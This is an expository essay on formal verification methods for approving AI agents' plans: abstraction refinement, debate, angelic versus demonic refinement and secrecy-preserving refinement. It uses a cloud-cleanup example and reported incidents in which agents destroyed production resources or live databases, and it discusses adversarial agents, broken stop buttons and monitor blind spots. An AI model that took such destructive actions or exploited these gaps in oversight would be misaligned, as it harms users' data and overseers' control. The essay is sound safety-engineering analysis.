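The general theory behind the verifier's approach is abstract interpretation, which Clarke and colleagues trace to 1977 work by Patrick and Radhia Cousot. An analysis of this kind runs a program on summaries of values instead of the values themselves. A summary might record only that a counter lies between 0 and 12, or that a file path begins with a certain folder name. If the analysis can't determine where a path leads, it has to allow for every place the path could lead. *Abstract Interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 2014) defines an over-approximation as one that includes all executions and perhaps a few spurious ones, which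 could never happen. An under-approximation includes some executions and no spurious ones.

The plan to list the resources, delete the duplicates and check the website is not an over-approximation, because it leaves out executions that could happen, such as one that deletes `orders-2`. It may not be an under-approximation either, because it may contain a step that can't happen, for instance if the agent has no access to the website.

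Partial checks don't give an over-approximation, even when they are technical. Cousot and Cousot observe that some commercial tools follow a program's loops only twice, so their results can't be assumed to cover everything the program does. They add that practitioners aren't always told this clearly enough. An engineer who watches an agent delete two duplicates correctly and then stops watching has similarly checked only part of the execution.

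A language model's behaviour is even harder to over-approximate. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) studies skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load. The scripts are ordinary programs, so an analyser can compute everything they could do and compare it with the capabilities that the skill declares. No such analysis works on the model, so Metere treats it as an adversary that may request anything and relies on software that intercepts each request. In terms of the four conditions, the possible steps therefore include every call that the agent's tools and credentials allow. Metere's central definition is also coarse. It compares kinds of capability, such as writing files, so a skill that has declared file writing would satisfy it whichever file it overwrote.

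An agent's good record doesn't show what it might do either. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, tested this in a small file-system sandbox. They described each situation with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent could write files and whether it had confirmation for a change. They built several safety filters from the same 4,000 logged episodes, in which a competent agent never came near the two routes to harm.

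One filter treated the frequencies in the logs as exact, so it gave hazards missing from the logs a probability of zero, certified zero risk and forbade nothing. An adversarial agent behind that filter caused harm in all 200 repetitions. The researchers' own filter treated an untried action as uncertain and blocked it if it could lead to harm. It forbade only 4.2% of combinations of situation and action. With this filter, the adversary caused no harm and a competent agent still succeeded 99% of the time.

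The guarantee depends on a list, made beforehand, of the possible results of each tool call. Baheri and Wei note that adding results to the list is always safe, but leaving out a possible one breaks the guarantee. The description of each call must also record every argument that matters, such as a file's path. "Delete a file" is not specific enough if only some files are disposable.

Over-approximation leads to false alarms. A check may find a route to harm in the abstract system that does not exist in the real one, so Clarke and colleagues treat a failed check as inconclusive. Grumberg (2002), in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, distinguishes weak preservation, in which true claims carry over from the abstraction to the real system, from strong preservation, in which false ones do too. Strong preservation would remove the false alarms, but in the experience of Clarke and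 colleagues, an abstraction exact enough to provide it usually simplifies very little. An overseer who rejects every plan whose execution could go wrong will therefore turn away some agents that would have done the job properly. Adding detail can sometimes settle whether an alarm is real, but the overseer still has to find out which detail to add.

Automated checks of plans take the same approach. *Soteria* (2026), for example, describes a system that checks every possible trace of a plan against a policy before the plan runs. But any such proof is about a mathematical model, and even the "concrete" system in the four conditions is a description that somebody wrote. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns that translating an agent's plain-language plan into formal terms introduces errors, and that verification may then run on an inaccurate model. A correct proof won't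 protect `orders-2` if the model of the cloud account omits it.

### Which claims carry over from plan to execution?

If the four conditions hold, the property "production never disappears" carries over from the plan to its execution. Every execution then follows a path through the plan's states, possibly with pauses, so if production never disappears on any of those paths, it never disappears during execution. The same reasoning works for other safety properties, which Abadi and Lamport define so that any violation shows up after a finite part of a run.

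A rule about order, such as "no deletion before the engineer confirms the list", is also a safety property. It fits the four conditions only if the plan tracks whether the engineer has confirmed, so that a deletion without confirmation leads to a bad state. A rule that counts steps may not carry over to the execution, because one step of the plan can take many tool calls.

The four conditions are not enough to guarantee that something will eventually happen. An agent that reads files all day and deletes nothing satisfies all four, because none of its steps changes the plan's state. An approval can therefore be sound even though the agent never does the job. Abadi and Lamport include their further condition to rule out executions that never do what the general specification requires.

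"The run can be stopped" doesn't carry over from plan to execution either, and this gap affects safety. Suppose the plan for the cloud account includes a step from every state to a state called "stopped". The four conditions can still hold if the stop button is broken, because step coverage ensures only that whatever happens is in the plan, so some planned steps may be impossible in practice. In the mirror case, a plan might have correctly included a way for the user to stop the agent between tool calls, but this would not have helped while the script was deleting files.

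Clarke and colleagues explain that abstraction adds behaviours, so a path in the abstract system may not exist in the real one. Research on planning often seeks a guarantee that such a path does exist, and confusingly calls an abstraction "sound" when it provides one. *Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) explains that, under this kind of soundness, an abstract plan that works must have at least one executable refinement. But the plan may have many other refinements, and those may be harmful.

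Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, analyses claims of the form "always possibly P", which mean that at every point in any run there is some continuation in which P becomes true. No property of single runs can express such a claim. Suppose some property of single runs did capture "the engineer can always stop the agent", and every run of a system had it. Now remove the runs in which the engineer stops the agent. The remaining runs are unchanged and still have the property, but stopping has become impossible. For the same reason, a trace in which nobody pressed the button can't show whether the button worked. (Some safety claims compare several runs, for instance to find out whether a secret affects what an agent publishes, and these go beyond the four conditions too.)

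One remedy is to replace a claim about what can happen with a claim about what must never happen. Lamport notes that a simpler claim, that an action is available in every state, is an ordinary safety property. So the plan can track whether the stop button works, and any state in which it doesn't counts as bad. An engineer might also want a stronger rule, that no new deletion begins after someone presses the button. Clarke and colleagues make a similar change for deadlock, in which a system gets stuck. A verifier proves that the system will continue, not just that it can. They add in a footnote that one of the three thinks people should want this anyway.

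Either claim still has to be true of the real account. Baheri and Wei assume that a halt command always works and leaves the system safe, which is reasonable between tool calls but doubtful during a long deletion. Lamport suggests that possibility claims need proof only for a model of the implementation, not for a high-level specification. For the engineer, this means testing the stop button during a deletion on the system the agent will use.

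## How can a reviewer find out which details a plan must show?

The four conditions require a plan to track every fact that a possible harm depends on, but they don't specify which facts those are. An engineer could ask the cleanup agent for the size, age, region and owner of all 40 resources and still miss the fact that matters. People who verify circuits and programs have the same problem. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) presents an algorithm for it that builds on Clarke and Grumberg's 1994 work with Long. The algorithm starts with a very coarse description and adds a distinction only when its absence causes a false alarm.

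### How the loop works

Abstraction refinement adds detail to a description that is too coarse to settle a question. This is different from refining a step. The algorithm decides where to add detail by using counterexamples, which are paths that lead to a violation of the safety claim.

1. Build: sort the concrete states into a few groups, and allow a step from one group to another if any state in the first has a step to any state in the second. The result is an over-approximation.
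2. Search: look for a path through the groups to a bad state. If there is none, the real system is safe too, and the loop ends.
3. Test: follow the path with real states. Begin with the real starting states, work out which states in the next group they can reach, and continue. If any state gets to the end of the path, the danger is real, and the loop ends.
4. Split: if the path breaks off, no real execution follows it, and the counterexample is spurious. Divide the group where it broke off, then search again.

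In one of the paper's examples, 12 states form four groups of three, and the search finds a path through all four groups. The third group contains states 7, 8 and 9. Real executions can reach only state 9 in that group, but only state 7 has a step into the last group, so no real execution can follow this path. The false alarm came from treating 7 and 9 as the same state. Separating them removes it, and the other groups can stay unchanged.

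The first description can be almost empty. *Craig Interpolation in Program Verification* (2026) describes a common version in which each distinction is a yes-or-no fact about the state, and the loop can start with no such facts. Removing one false path may leave others for later rounds to remove.

### Two rounds on the cloud account

Suppose the engineer's first description records only whether production is intact, and assumes that a delete call may remove any resource. The search finds a path to harm in which a single delete call damages production. To test whether this path is real, the engineer checks what the agent's credential allows. If the agent can delete `orders-2`, the engineer should reject the plan, because rewording it wouldn't remove the path.

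Now suppose that software in front of the account blocks any delete call whose target isn't on a list of 12 identifiers the engineer has approved. `orders-2` isn't on the list, so the agent can't delete it. The engineer adds the distinction "the resource is on the approved list", which separates the calls the software allows from those it blocks.

The second search finds a narrower path, in which the agent deletes a listed resource that belongs to production. (A program would have tested every version of the first path at once, but a person has to check facts one by one.) The engineer compares the 12 identifiers with a log of what the accidental second run of the set-up script created. If one of them is missing from the log and belongs to production, the path is real. If the log accounts for all 12, the path is spurious, and the engineer records that the list contains only duplicates. A third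 search then finds no way for the agent to damage production.

The engineer needed the 12 identifiers, the log and evidence that the software enforces the list. The size, age and region of the resources never came up.

### When does the loop end?

For a system with finitely many states, the loop always ends, because each split makes the groups smaller and no group can have fewer than one state. It either proves the claim or finds a real counterexample. But it may add more detail than necessary. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest adequate split is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it quickly in every case, so their program looks for a good split that may not be the coarsest. They tried it on a Fujitsu multimedia processor that two leading checkers had failed to verify. After simplifying 144 of about 350 variables and adding detail three times, it found a previously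 unknown bug.

Software can have infinitely many states, in which case the loop may add distinctions forever. *A Decade of Software Model Checking with SLAM* describes how often this mattered at Microsoft, which used the method on Windows device drivers, the programs that control hardware. One rule was that a driver must alternate between acquiring and releasing a lock. In a sample program, both operations happened only if a number x was greater than zero. The first description ignored x, so the search found a path, impossible for any value of x, that skipped the acquisition but still released the lock. SLAM added the fact "x is greater than zero" and proved that the program obeyed the rule.

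SLAM reached a definite answer more than 96% of the time on large classes of drivers. Late in the development of Windows 7, after every other tool had run, the product built on SLAM found 270 real bugs in 140 drivers.

Stopping the loop early can leave false alarms but can't produce a false pass, because every description along the way is an over-approximation. For one family of systems, *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Generalized Graph Transformation Systems (Full Version)* (2025) proves that the loop eventually finds any real violation if it always handles the shortest counterexample first. The loop can then run forever only if the system is safe, but a reviewer can't tell an endless run from a long one. A reviewer who runs out of time therefore hasn't proven the plan safe, however many alarms turned out to be false.

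All of this requires a model of the system to test paths against. SLAM analysed the driver's actual code, but people had to write simplified versions of the Windows functions that the driver calls. Ideally, these versions allow at least every behaviour of the real functions, because SLAM could wrongly pass a driver if one were missing.

### Asking for detail in a plan

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists applying this loop to agents' plans as an open research direction. A checker would ignore low-risk actions, such as read-only queries, and add detail whenever an alarm proved false. The proposal is for automatic checkers, and extending it to human reviewers is an extrapolation that no trials support, but the steps carry over fairly naturally. For each step that changes something, the reviewer looks for the worst outcome that still fits the step's wording and asks what makes that outcome impossible.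 The steps below come from the cloud account and from three of the recorded incidents.

| Step as an agent might describe it | Harmful way to carry it out | Detail to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the duplicates | Delete `orders-2` | The 12 identifiers, and what blocks other deletions |
| Remove the new resources through Terraform | Destroy the real platform, using an old state file | The resources that the state file lists |
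| Compare the database's structure with the saved instructions | Empty the live database | The address of the shadow database |
| Delete the old mirror | Follow links into the live project | Where the links lead, and how the script treats them |

Reading all the code would also answer these questions, but it would take much longer. The reviewer can also leave whole steps vague. For example, "Check that the website still loads" needs no more detail if the check only reads a page.

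These questions are easy to write after the damage is done. A program searches every path through its description, while a person thinks of only a few. Someone who has never lost files through a Windows junction, for example, is unlikely to ask about junctions. A human reviewer who follows the loop therefore saves effort but has no guarantee that every path was checked.

Language models may be able to help with the search. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026) describes a system for checking ordinary code. AI agents make the judgements that a formal checker can't, and the checker establishes the results. When a counterexample is unrealistic, the system tightens its descriptions of what each function assumes and guarantees. The system has found bugs in real drivers.

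In the classical loop, a false path stays excluded once a split has removed it. This is not guaranteed when an agent rewrites the plan after each question. *AutoCedar* (2026), which has a language model write access-control policies, points out that the model's next draft can bring back an earlier failure. So the reviewer has to check the whole revised plan against all the earlier questions. For example, an agent that adds the 12 identifiers in one draft may drop the restriction on other deletions in the next.

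### A critic who points to one detail

A second AI model, rather than the reviewer, could look for the harmful path. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two models argue in front of a human judge, on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They show how a dispute over a huge calculation can be narrowed to one fact that the judge can check. One model, Alice, states how many prime numbers there are up to some limit and how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and the other model, Bob, says which. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge tests.

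In a related method called cross-examination, one side writes out every step of a calculation and the other points to one alleged error. The judge checks only that step. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that for a calculation by a circuit with s logic gates, the judge needs to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits. For about a million gates that is 23 bits, most of which give the location of the alleged error.

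By extension, the cleanup agent would write out all its delete commands, a critic would point to the one that names `orders-2`, and the engineer would look up that one resource. If a capable critic didn't object to the other commands, that would be some evidence that they are harmless. The critic should be free to agree, as in the experiments in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), because a critic that must always object will raise false alarms for the engineer to check.

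The proof about the 23 bits assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols in which an honest debater can win with limited computation, even against an unlimited opponent. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes a remaining problem, obfuscated arguments, in which one part of a long argument is false and neither debater knows which. With a 300-line clean-up script, for example, the agent and the critic might both suspect that something is dangerous without being able to name the line. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies protocols with a single AI prover and no opposing debater, but its proofs are also about computations, not about something like a cloud account.

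Irving and colleagues suggest one debate per action for an AI that acts in the world, because each action may depend on the result of the last. A single debate about a plan can cover only what is already settled when the engineer approves the plan.

### Can the reviewer trust the details?

In the original algorithm, the test runs on the circuit or program itself, but a reviewer usually has to ask the agent, whose answer may rest on the same false belief as its plan. That happened when Grigorev's agent argued for `terraform destroy`. Debate has the same weakness. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin toss if nobody reveals the coin.

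No one has a full model of a shell or a web service. A shell command can start almost any program on the machine, and *NaSh* (2025), which proposes safeguards for a shell operated by a language model, notes that no tool can automatically analyse the code of some of those programs. Even the proofs in *Soteria* assume that the tool descriptions are accurate.

A dry run can supply some of the missing facts, because it shows a command's effects before they become permanent. *ShellVis* (2026) describes `try`, a Linux tool that does this for any command typed after it. NaSh would run every command in a sandbox and summarise the changes, so the user doesn't have to look for them. A similar tool for Windows might have shown the developer with the mirror that the script was about to delete files outside the mirror. But a sandbox for files can't contain a request to another company's server, such as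 the one that deleted PocketOS's database. A dry run also follows only one execution path, so it is most useful when the agent then runs exactly the same command.

Documenting what each tool can change would help with paths that nobody has tried. Shseer, a program that looks for bugs in shell scripts, depends on a complete description of each command's effects on files, and *Caruca* (2025) presents a system that produces such descriptions automatically. People can share this work. Microsoft applied the same rules to thousands of drivers. Engineers and interns with no background in verification wrote or revised about 150 of the roughly 210 rules in use.

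However, agents often improvise. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) compared the commands agents ran with the documentation of the skills they were using. In one run of 93 commands, only 3.2% matched the documentation word for word, and 36.6% were of a kind it didn't contain. The share of undocumented kinds was similar in a later run. Analysing the documentation is still somewhat useful, but a reviewer can't tell from it which command the agent will write.

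An independent critic can check the agent's answers if it has its own access to the evidence, such as permission to read the cloud account and look up `orders-2`. A critic that sees only the plan and the agent's explanation may adopt the agent's mistake, as Anthropic's test monitor did with Mythos 5. If the reviewer still can't tell whether a harmful path is real, the cautious choice is to reject the plan or remove the permission that the path requires.

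## Is it enough that a plan can be carried out safely?

The engineer with 40 cloud resources can be sure that the 12 duplicates can be deleted safely, because 12 delete commands with the right identifiers would do it. But the engineer still doesn't know which commands the agent will run. Research on AI planning has mostly focused on whether an abstract plan has at least one refinement that works, since a planner that finds one can use it. An overseer doesn't choose the refinement, so every refinement the agent might choose has to be safe.

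### A five-step plan with 100,000 refinements

Suppose a plan has five steps, and the agent can carry out each step in ten ways, one of which is unsafe. An execution is safe only if the agent avoids the unsafe option at all five steps. The plan has 10⁵ = 100,000 refinements, of which 9⁵ = 59,049 are safe. That is far more than a planner needs, but an agent that chose uniformly at random would be safe only 59% of the time.

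Knowing that a safe refinement exists therefore gives little assurance that execution will be safe. A five-step plan would still have a safe refinement if nine of the ten options at every step were unsafe, but only one refinement in 100,000 would be safe. The risk also grows with the length of the plan. With one unsafe option in ten at each step, random choices would be safe 73% of the time over three steps and 43% over eight. For five random choices to be safe 99% of the time, only about one option in 500 could be unsafe at each step.

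Real agents don't choose at random, because a model has learned which commands people normally use for a task and sees the result of each step before choosing the next. A competent agent may therefore be safe much more than 59% of the time. But the same preferences can also lead it to choose a harmful option. Grigorev's agent chose `terraform destroy` because running one command seemed simpler than making many deletions.

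An agent's errors may also share a cause. Suppose it takes the unsafe option one time in ten at each of five steps. If all its errors come from a single false belief, such as mistaking production for staging, they occur in the same runs and 90% of runs are safe. If no two errors occur in the same run, only 50% of runs are safe. So an overseer who knows the error rate of every step still doesn't know the error rate of the plan. And if somebody is steering the agent towards harm, for instance through instructions hidden on a web page, the share of safe refinements hardly matters, because the attacker needs only one unsafe refinement.

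### Why planners need only one refinement

Hierarchical planners are programs that outline a solution before filling in the details. In an approach that goes back to ABSTRIPS, a 1970s system, the outline ignores some of the conditions an action requires. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, give the example of a robot that has to get from one room to another and leave the door between them closed, as it was at the start. The outline ignores the door and has one step, going to the other room. To refine the outline, the planner adds a step before it to open the door and a step after it to close the door.

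If the planner can't fill a gap, it backtracks by dropping the outline and trying another. This uses only computing time, because the robot hasn't moved yet. But an agent with an approved plan often works out the details while carrying it out, and by the time it discovers that a refinement was bad, it may already have deleted something.

One property from this research, ordered monotonicity, does cover all refinements. As Knoblock (1993) describes it in *Automatically Generating Abstractions for Planning*, no refinement of an abstract plan changes the facts that the abstract plan established. His program, ALPINE, sorts facts into levels so that work on the details can't disturb the levels above. What counts as a detail depends on the task. If a robot only has to move boxes between rooms, doors are a detail, since it can open them on the way. If it has to open or close a particular door, it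 may need to plan a route to that door, so ALPINE can't leave doors until later.

Ordered monotonicity is close to what an overseer wants, but it protects only the facts that the abstract plan established. In the cloud account, one such fact is "no duplicates remain", which stays true even if the execution also destroys production. Knoblock also notes that the property doesn't guarantee that a refinement exists.

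The downward refinement property, as Bacchus and Yang defined it in *The Downward Refinement Property* (1991), guarantees that if a problem has any concrete solution, the planner can refine every abstract solution, or outline, into a concrete one without backtracking to another outline. The property fails, for example, when an outline that ignores doors leads through a locked one, even though a longer route would work. Few real problems have the property, because an outline leaves out conditions that can decide whether it works. Helmert (2006), in *The Fast Downward Planning System*, says that planners can rarely guarantee it.

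Bacchus and Yang therefore modelled what happens when an abstract solution can be refined at the next level only with probability p. In their model, each solution has B candidate refinements, and the planner may have to go down several levels before an abstract solution fails.

- If p is 1, the planner never has to backtrack.
- If p is below 1/B, most outlines are dead ends, but the planner finds this out quickly.
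- If p lies between 1/B and 1, the search is hardest, because bad outlines can survive for several levels before they fail.

With ten candidates and a p of 0.5, the extra work from backtracking grows roughly fivefold with each added level. The number of candidates, B, is usually large, so imperfect hierarchies tend to fall in this middle range. In experiments, planning with a hierarchy was sometimes slower than planning without one.

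This p measures how often a plan has some working refinement, not how safe the plan is, and it can equal 1 for a five-step plan that goes wrong 41% of the time. Extra options also help a planner but hurt an overseer. Suppose each of ten ways to carry out a step is safe with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The planner will almost certainly have a safe one to use, since the chance that none is safe is one in ten billion, but the chance that all ten are safe is only 35%.

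### Who picks the refinement?

Computer scientists call a choice angelic if whoever makes it wants the plan to succeed, and demonic if the analysis has to allow for the worst option. An angelic description of an abstract step gives the set of states that at least one refinement of the step can reach. The planner chooses the refinement and can pick one that reaches the goal, so a plan counts as a solution if at least one state in the set meets the goal.

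The exact set of reachable states is often hard to compute, so the planner can use two approximations instead. The lower set (an under-approximation) may miss some reachable states, and the upper set (an over-approximation) may include some unreachable ones. The planner can commit to a plan before working out the details if the lower set includes a goal state, and it can discard the plan if the upper set includes none. Otherwise, it has to add detail. Plans accepted this way have the downward refinement property, because the planner has already established that a working refinement exists.

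The demonic reading uses the same set of reachable states, but a step fails if any of them is harmful. The four ways of carrying out "delete the duplicates" end in four different states. The step passes the angelic test because one of these is the state the engineer wants, but it fails the demonic test because the other three lack production resources.

An overseer can use both approximations. If the upper set contains no harmful state, no refinement ends in harm, and if the lower set contains one, at least one refinement does. But these sets include only the states in which a refinement ends. An agent that deleted the customer database and restored it within the same step would pass, even though the website was down in between. To catch this, the overseer needs a description that includes the intermediate states.

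The demonic reading judges even a well-meaning agent by the worst thing it could do, because the overseer can't predict its choice. The agent that deleted PocketOS's data, for example, was trying to fix a mismatched credential. Hardly any plan would pass this test if the agent had full shell access, but the overseer can make the test easier to pass by removing options, such as by giving the agent a credential that works only on the 12 duplicates.

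If software has a formal description of the actions, it can check whether some execution of a program achieves a result or whether all executions do. Cui, Kuang and Liu (2022), in *Automatic Verification of Sound Abstractions for Generalized Planning*, use a separate formula for each. Where a program offers a choice between two actions, the "some" formula joins them with "or" and the "all" formula joins them with "and". Their system verified abstractions in seven planning domains within seconds, though the domains were small and fully specified, such as stacks of blocks.

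### When do all refinements have the same effect?

The choice of refinement matters less if every refinement of a step leads to the same result. In *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024) work out when this is true. They give a detailed and an abstract description of an agent in the situation calculus, a logical language for stating what actions require and what they change.

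A refinement mapping connects the two descriptions by giving each abstract action a program of concrete actions, which may include choices, and each abstract fact a concrete condition. (Abadi and Lamport use the same term for a map in the other direction, from detailed states to general ones.) In the main example, an agent must take a shipment from a warehouse to a café. The abstract action "deliver" becomes "unload the shipment, then get a signature", and the fact "delivered" becomes "unloaded and signed for". "Take route A" becomes a program that takes any open road to a certain junction and then any open road onwards.

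The mapping by itself guarantees nothing. The two descriptions must also be related by a bisimulation, which pairs abstract situations with concrete ones. Each pair has to meet three demands:

1. The two situations agree on every abstract fact.
2. If an abstract action is possible, the agent can carry out its program in at least one way that leads to another matching pair.
3. If the agent can complete the program in some way, the abstract action is possible, and the two results match.

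The four conditions for a sound approval use a one-way simulation, because the plan only has to match what the agent can do. A bisimulation requires a match in both directions. An abstract description is a sound abstraction if, for every way the concrete world might be, there is an abstract version that is bisimilar to it.

Soundness guarantees that a working abstract plan has a working refinement. It also guarantees that all refinements of a plan lead to the same abstract facts, because each abstract action has exactly one result in this framework and the third demand makes every completed program match it. If a sequence of steps has any executable refinement, the agent can carry out the earlier steps in any way and still be able to carry out the next one, so it can refine each step independently without backtracking. Whichever roads the agent takes along route A, the shipment reaches the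 same place and the rest of the plan still works.

For an overseer, the weak point is the phrase "every abstract fact". Suppose "delete the duplicates" maps to a program that allows all four ways of doing it, and the abstract facts include "production is intact". That fact is true after some of the four and false after others, so the abstraction isn't sound. In such a case, Banihashemi and colleagues suggest that the designer either switch to more abstract facts that are the same in every result, or split the action into several.

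Both repairs are mathematically valid, but the first could be disastrous for an overseer. If the only abstract fact is "the clean-up has run", all four results agree on it, so the theorem holds even if the clean-up destroys production. The second repair splits the action into separate steps, such as "delete these 12 identifiers" and "destroy everything in this state file", which the engineer can tell apart before approving anything.

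The guarantee also applies only after the agent has completed a step, and only to programs in the mapping, so it doesn't cover an agent that stops halfway or improvises. For monitoring, Banihashemi and colleagues also require that any sequence of concrete actions the agent could perform be a refinement of some abstract sequence, or the start of such a refinement. An agent with a shell and a password from an unrelated file would probably violate this constraint.

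Later versions of the framework allow for an environment that makes its own choices, such as how a coin lands. If an abstract strategy works whatever the environment does, and the agent can always complete the abstract actions, then some concrete refinement of the strategy also works whatever the environment does. The environment's choices are demonic, but the agent's are still angelic, because the theorem guarantees only that a good refinement exists. An overseer who can't predict the agent has to treat its choices as demonic too.

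### Abstractions written by language models

*A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (2024) shows how to compute an abstract description from a detailed one and a refinement mapping, but only under certain restrictions. Experts need a lot of time to write abstractions by hand, so researchers have tried using language models for this, which already write the plans that people approve.

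*Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* tested GPT-4o, a much weaker model than today's, on 35 small planning domains. Human experts scored how many of the necessary changes it made. It made almost all of them when it only had to drop a detail, such as the view from a hotel room. It averaged about 80% when it had to merge a sequence of actions, such as "enter username" and "enter password" into "log in", and about 61% for alternative sequences, such as holding a workshop in a lecture hall or online.

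GPT-4o was better at merging actions than at defining the facts that go with them. For an overseer, the facts matter more, because a harm is visible in a plan only if the plan's facts can describe it. The model's plain-language explanations were also sometimes inconsistent with the abstractions it had produced, so a reviewer who read only the explanation could have approved an abstraction that didn't match it. The experiment didn't formally check whether any abstraction was sound.

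More recent models also struggled with a harder version of the task. Cui, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Abstraction Generation for Generalized Planning with Pretrained Large Language Models*, asked four models for abstractions that would work for every problem of a given type. For a robot that carries balls between rooms, a good abstraction counts the balls still in the wrong place, much as a plan for the cloud account might count the duplicates left. The models had either one attempt or up to ten rounds of automatic debugging, in which software reported where an abstraction had failed. The table shows the share of new test problems solved, averaged across seven domains.

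| Model | Single attempt | With debugging |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 | 24% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0% | 23% |
| Qwen-3 | 0% | 7% |

No model solved any problem in two of the domains, partly because the format was too limited to express, for example, the distance between two points. But GPT-5.2 also made a mistake about the world, often assuming that an agent collecting spanners along a one-way corridor could walk back.

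Debugging helped every model, but it tested only the angelic reading. The software tried to refine the abstract plan on a few training problems and stopped once it found one sequence of concrete actions that reached the goal. An abstraction could pass even if most of its other refinements failed or did damage. Cui and colleagues say their method can't guarantee correctness.

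## Can an execution that matches the plan still do harm?

An execution can match an approved plan at every step and still reveal a secret, leave sensitive data behind, or temporarily destroy something before reaching a good result. The four conditions for a sound approval prevent leftover data and temporary damage if the plan's states can describe them. They don't prevent leaks, because whether an output leaks a secret depends on what the output would have been if the secret had been different.

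### A permitted output that reveals a secret

Suppose a specification lets a program output either 0 or 1, whatever the value of a secret bit. Someone who knows only the specification learns nothing about the secret from the output. The four programs in the table are all valid refinements of this specification because each outputs only 0 or 1.

| Program | Output if the secret is 0 | Output if the secret is 1 | Reveals the secret? |
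|---|---|---|---|
| Always output 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Always output 1 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Output the secret | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Output the opposite of the secret | 1 | 0 | Yes |

This is the refinement paradox, which *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) traces to Jacob (1989). *The Shadow Knows* (Morgan, 2007) illustrates it with a visible variable v and a hidden variable h. Ordinary refinement lets a programmer replace "choose v from T" with "set v to h", as long as h belongs to T. An observer who knows the code can then read h from v.

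No single run of the leaking program looks wrong. When the secret is 1, it outputs 1, and so does the harmless program that always outputs 1. An overseer can't mark any output as a bad state, so all four conditions can hold while the program leaks the secret.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a theory of claims like this one. A trace property is a set of permitted traces, and a system has the property if all its traces belong to the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each represented by the complete set of traces it can produce. Secrecy policies are the best-known examples, but a limit on the mean response time over all executions is also a hyperproperty, since one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast.

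Refinement removes traces, which can't break a trace property. But a hyperproperty can require that if one trace is possible, another is too. In the example of the secret bit, if the program can output 1 when the secret is 1, it must also be able to output 1 when the secret is 0. A refinement that removes only the second possibility breaks the policy without adding any new behaviour.

Clarkson and Schneider show that refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that stay true when runs are removed. These include some secrecy policies, such as observational determinism, which requires that two runs that look the same to an outsider at the start continue to look the same. Removing runs can't create a pair that violates this requirement. The specification "output 0 or 1" violates it before any refinement, because two runs that start alike can produce different outputs.

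A verifier can check such a policy by running two copies of the system side by side, with different secrets, and treating any difference in their public outputs as a bad state. Clarkson and Schneider prove that this kind of check works whenever a fixed number of finite traces can expose a violation. The four conditions could then be applied to the pair, although they don't cover secrecy in a single copy.

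*A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (2009) suggests that "paradox" may be an overstatement, because refinement is meant to preserve the properties that a specification describes, not properties of the specification itself. That is fair to the method, but an overseer who reads "output 0 or 1" may assume that the choice does not depend on the secret, and never think to state that as a requirement.

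Suppose an agent's approved plan is to copy customer complaints to a public issue tracker, remove the names, and give each complaint a unique six-digit reference number. The agent uses the last six digits of each customer's phone number. These numbers fit the plan, and a random generator could have produced them, but anyone who knows a customer's phone number can now find that customer's complaint. A rule against copying phone digits would prevent this, but the agent could still add 1 to each phone number and use the last six digits of the result. The plan has to say how the agent chooses the numbers, for example by taking the next one from a counter.

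### How the seL4 proof dealt with the paradox

The developers of seL4 had to solve this problem for a working operating system. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2009) spent about 25 person-years proving that its C code does only what an abstract specification of the kernel allows. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues later proved, in *seL4*, that the kernel can keep information in one partition, or group of programs, from reaching another except where the configuration allows it.

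Their proof compares two situations that agree on everything allowed to influence a given partition but may differ elsewhere. After the same number of steps, the partition's contents must be identical in both. They proved this for the abstract specification, then used the earlier refinement proof to extend the result to the kernel's 8,830 lines of C.

The original specification said only that the scheduler, which decides what runs next, could pick any ready program thread or leave the processor idle. Matichuk and Murray point out in *Extensible Specifications for Automatic Re-Use of Specifications and Proofs* that this allows a malicious scheduler to choose the next thread by looking at a secret. Another program could then learn something about the secret from when it got to run.

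The solution was to have the specification settle every choice that a program could observe and leave the others open. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues explain in *Noninterference for Operating System Kernels* that a secrecy property that survives refinement has to rule out open choices that programs can observe, because an implementation could use secret data to settle them. Besides scheduling, the specification had left open the order in which the kernel assigned certain memory identifiers and the order in which it deleted access rights. An early version of the change altered about 2% of the specification's roughly 5,500 lines.

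The project took about 51 person-months, of which 23 went into making the specification more deterministic and 26 into the secrecy proof. It also revealed leaks that surprised people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel deletes an object when the last access right to it disappears, so the effect of giving up a right depends on whether another partition still holds a right to the same object. The researchers closed this leak by requiring a spare copy of every right that crosses a partition boundary, stored where no program can delete it.

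Other researchers have changed the rules of refinement instead of the specification. Morgan gives each hidden variable a "shadow", the set of values it could still have as far as an observer knows. A refinement may enlarge this set but not shrink it, which rules out replacing "choose v from T" with "set v to h". Mantel (2001) proposes refinement operations that preserve secrecy.

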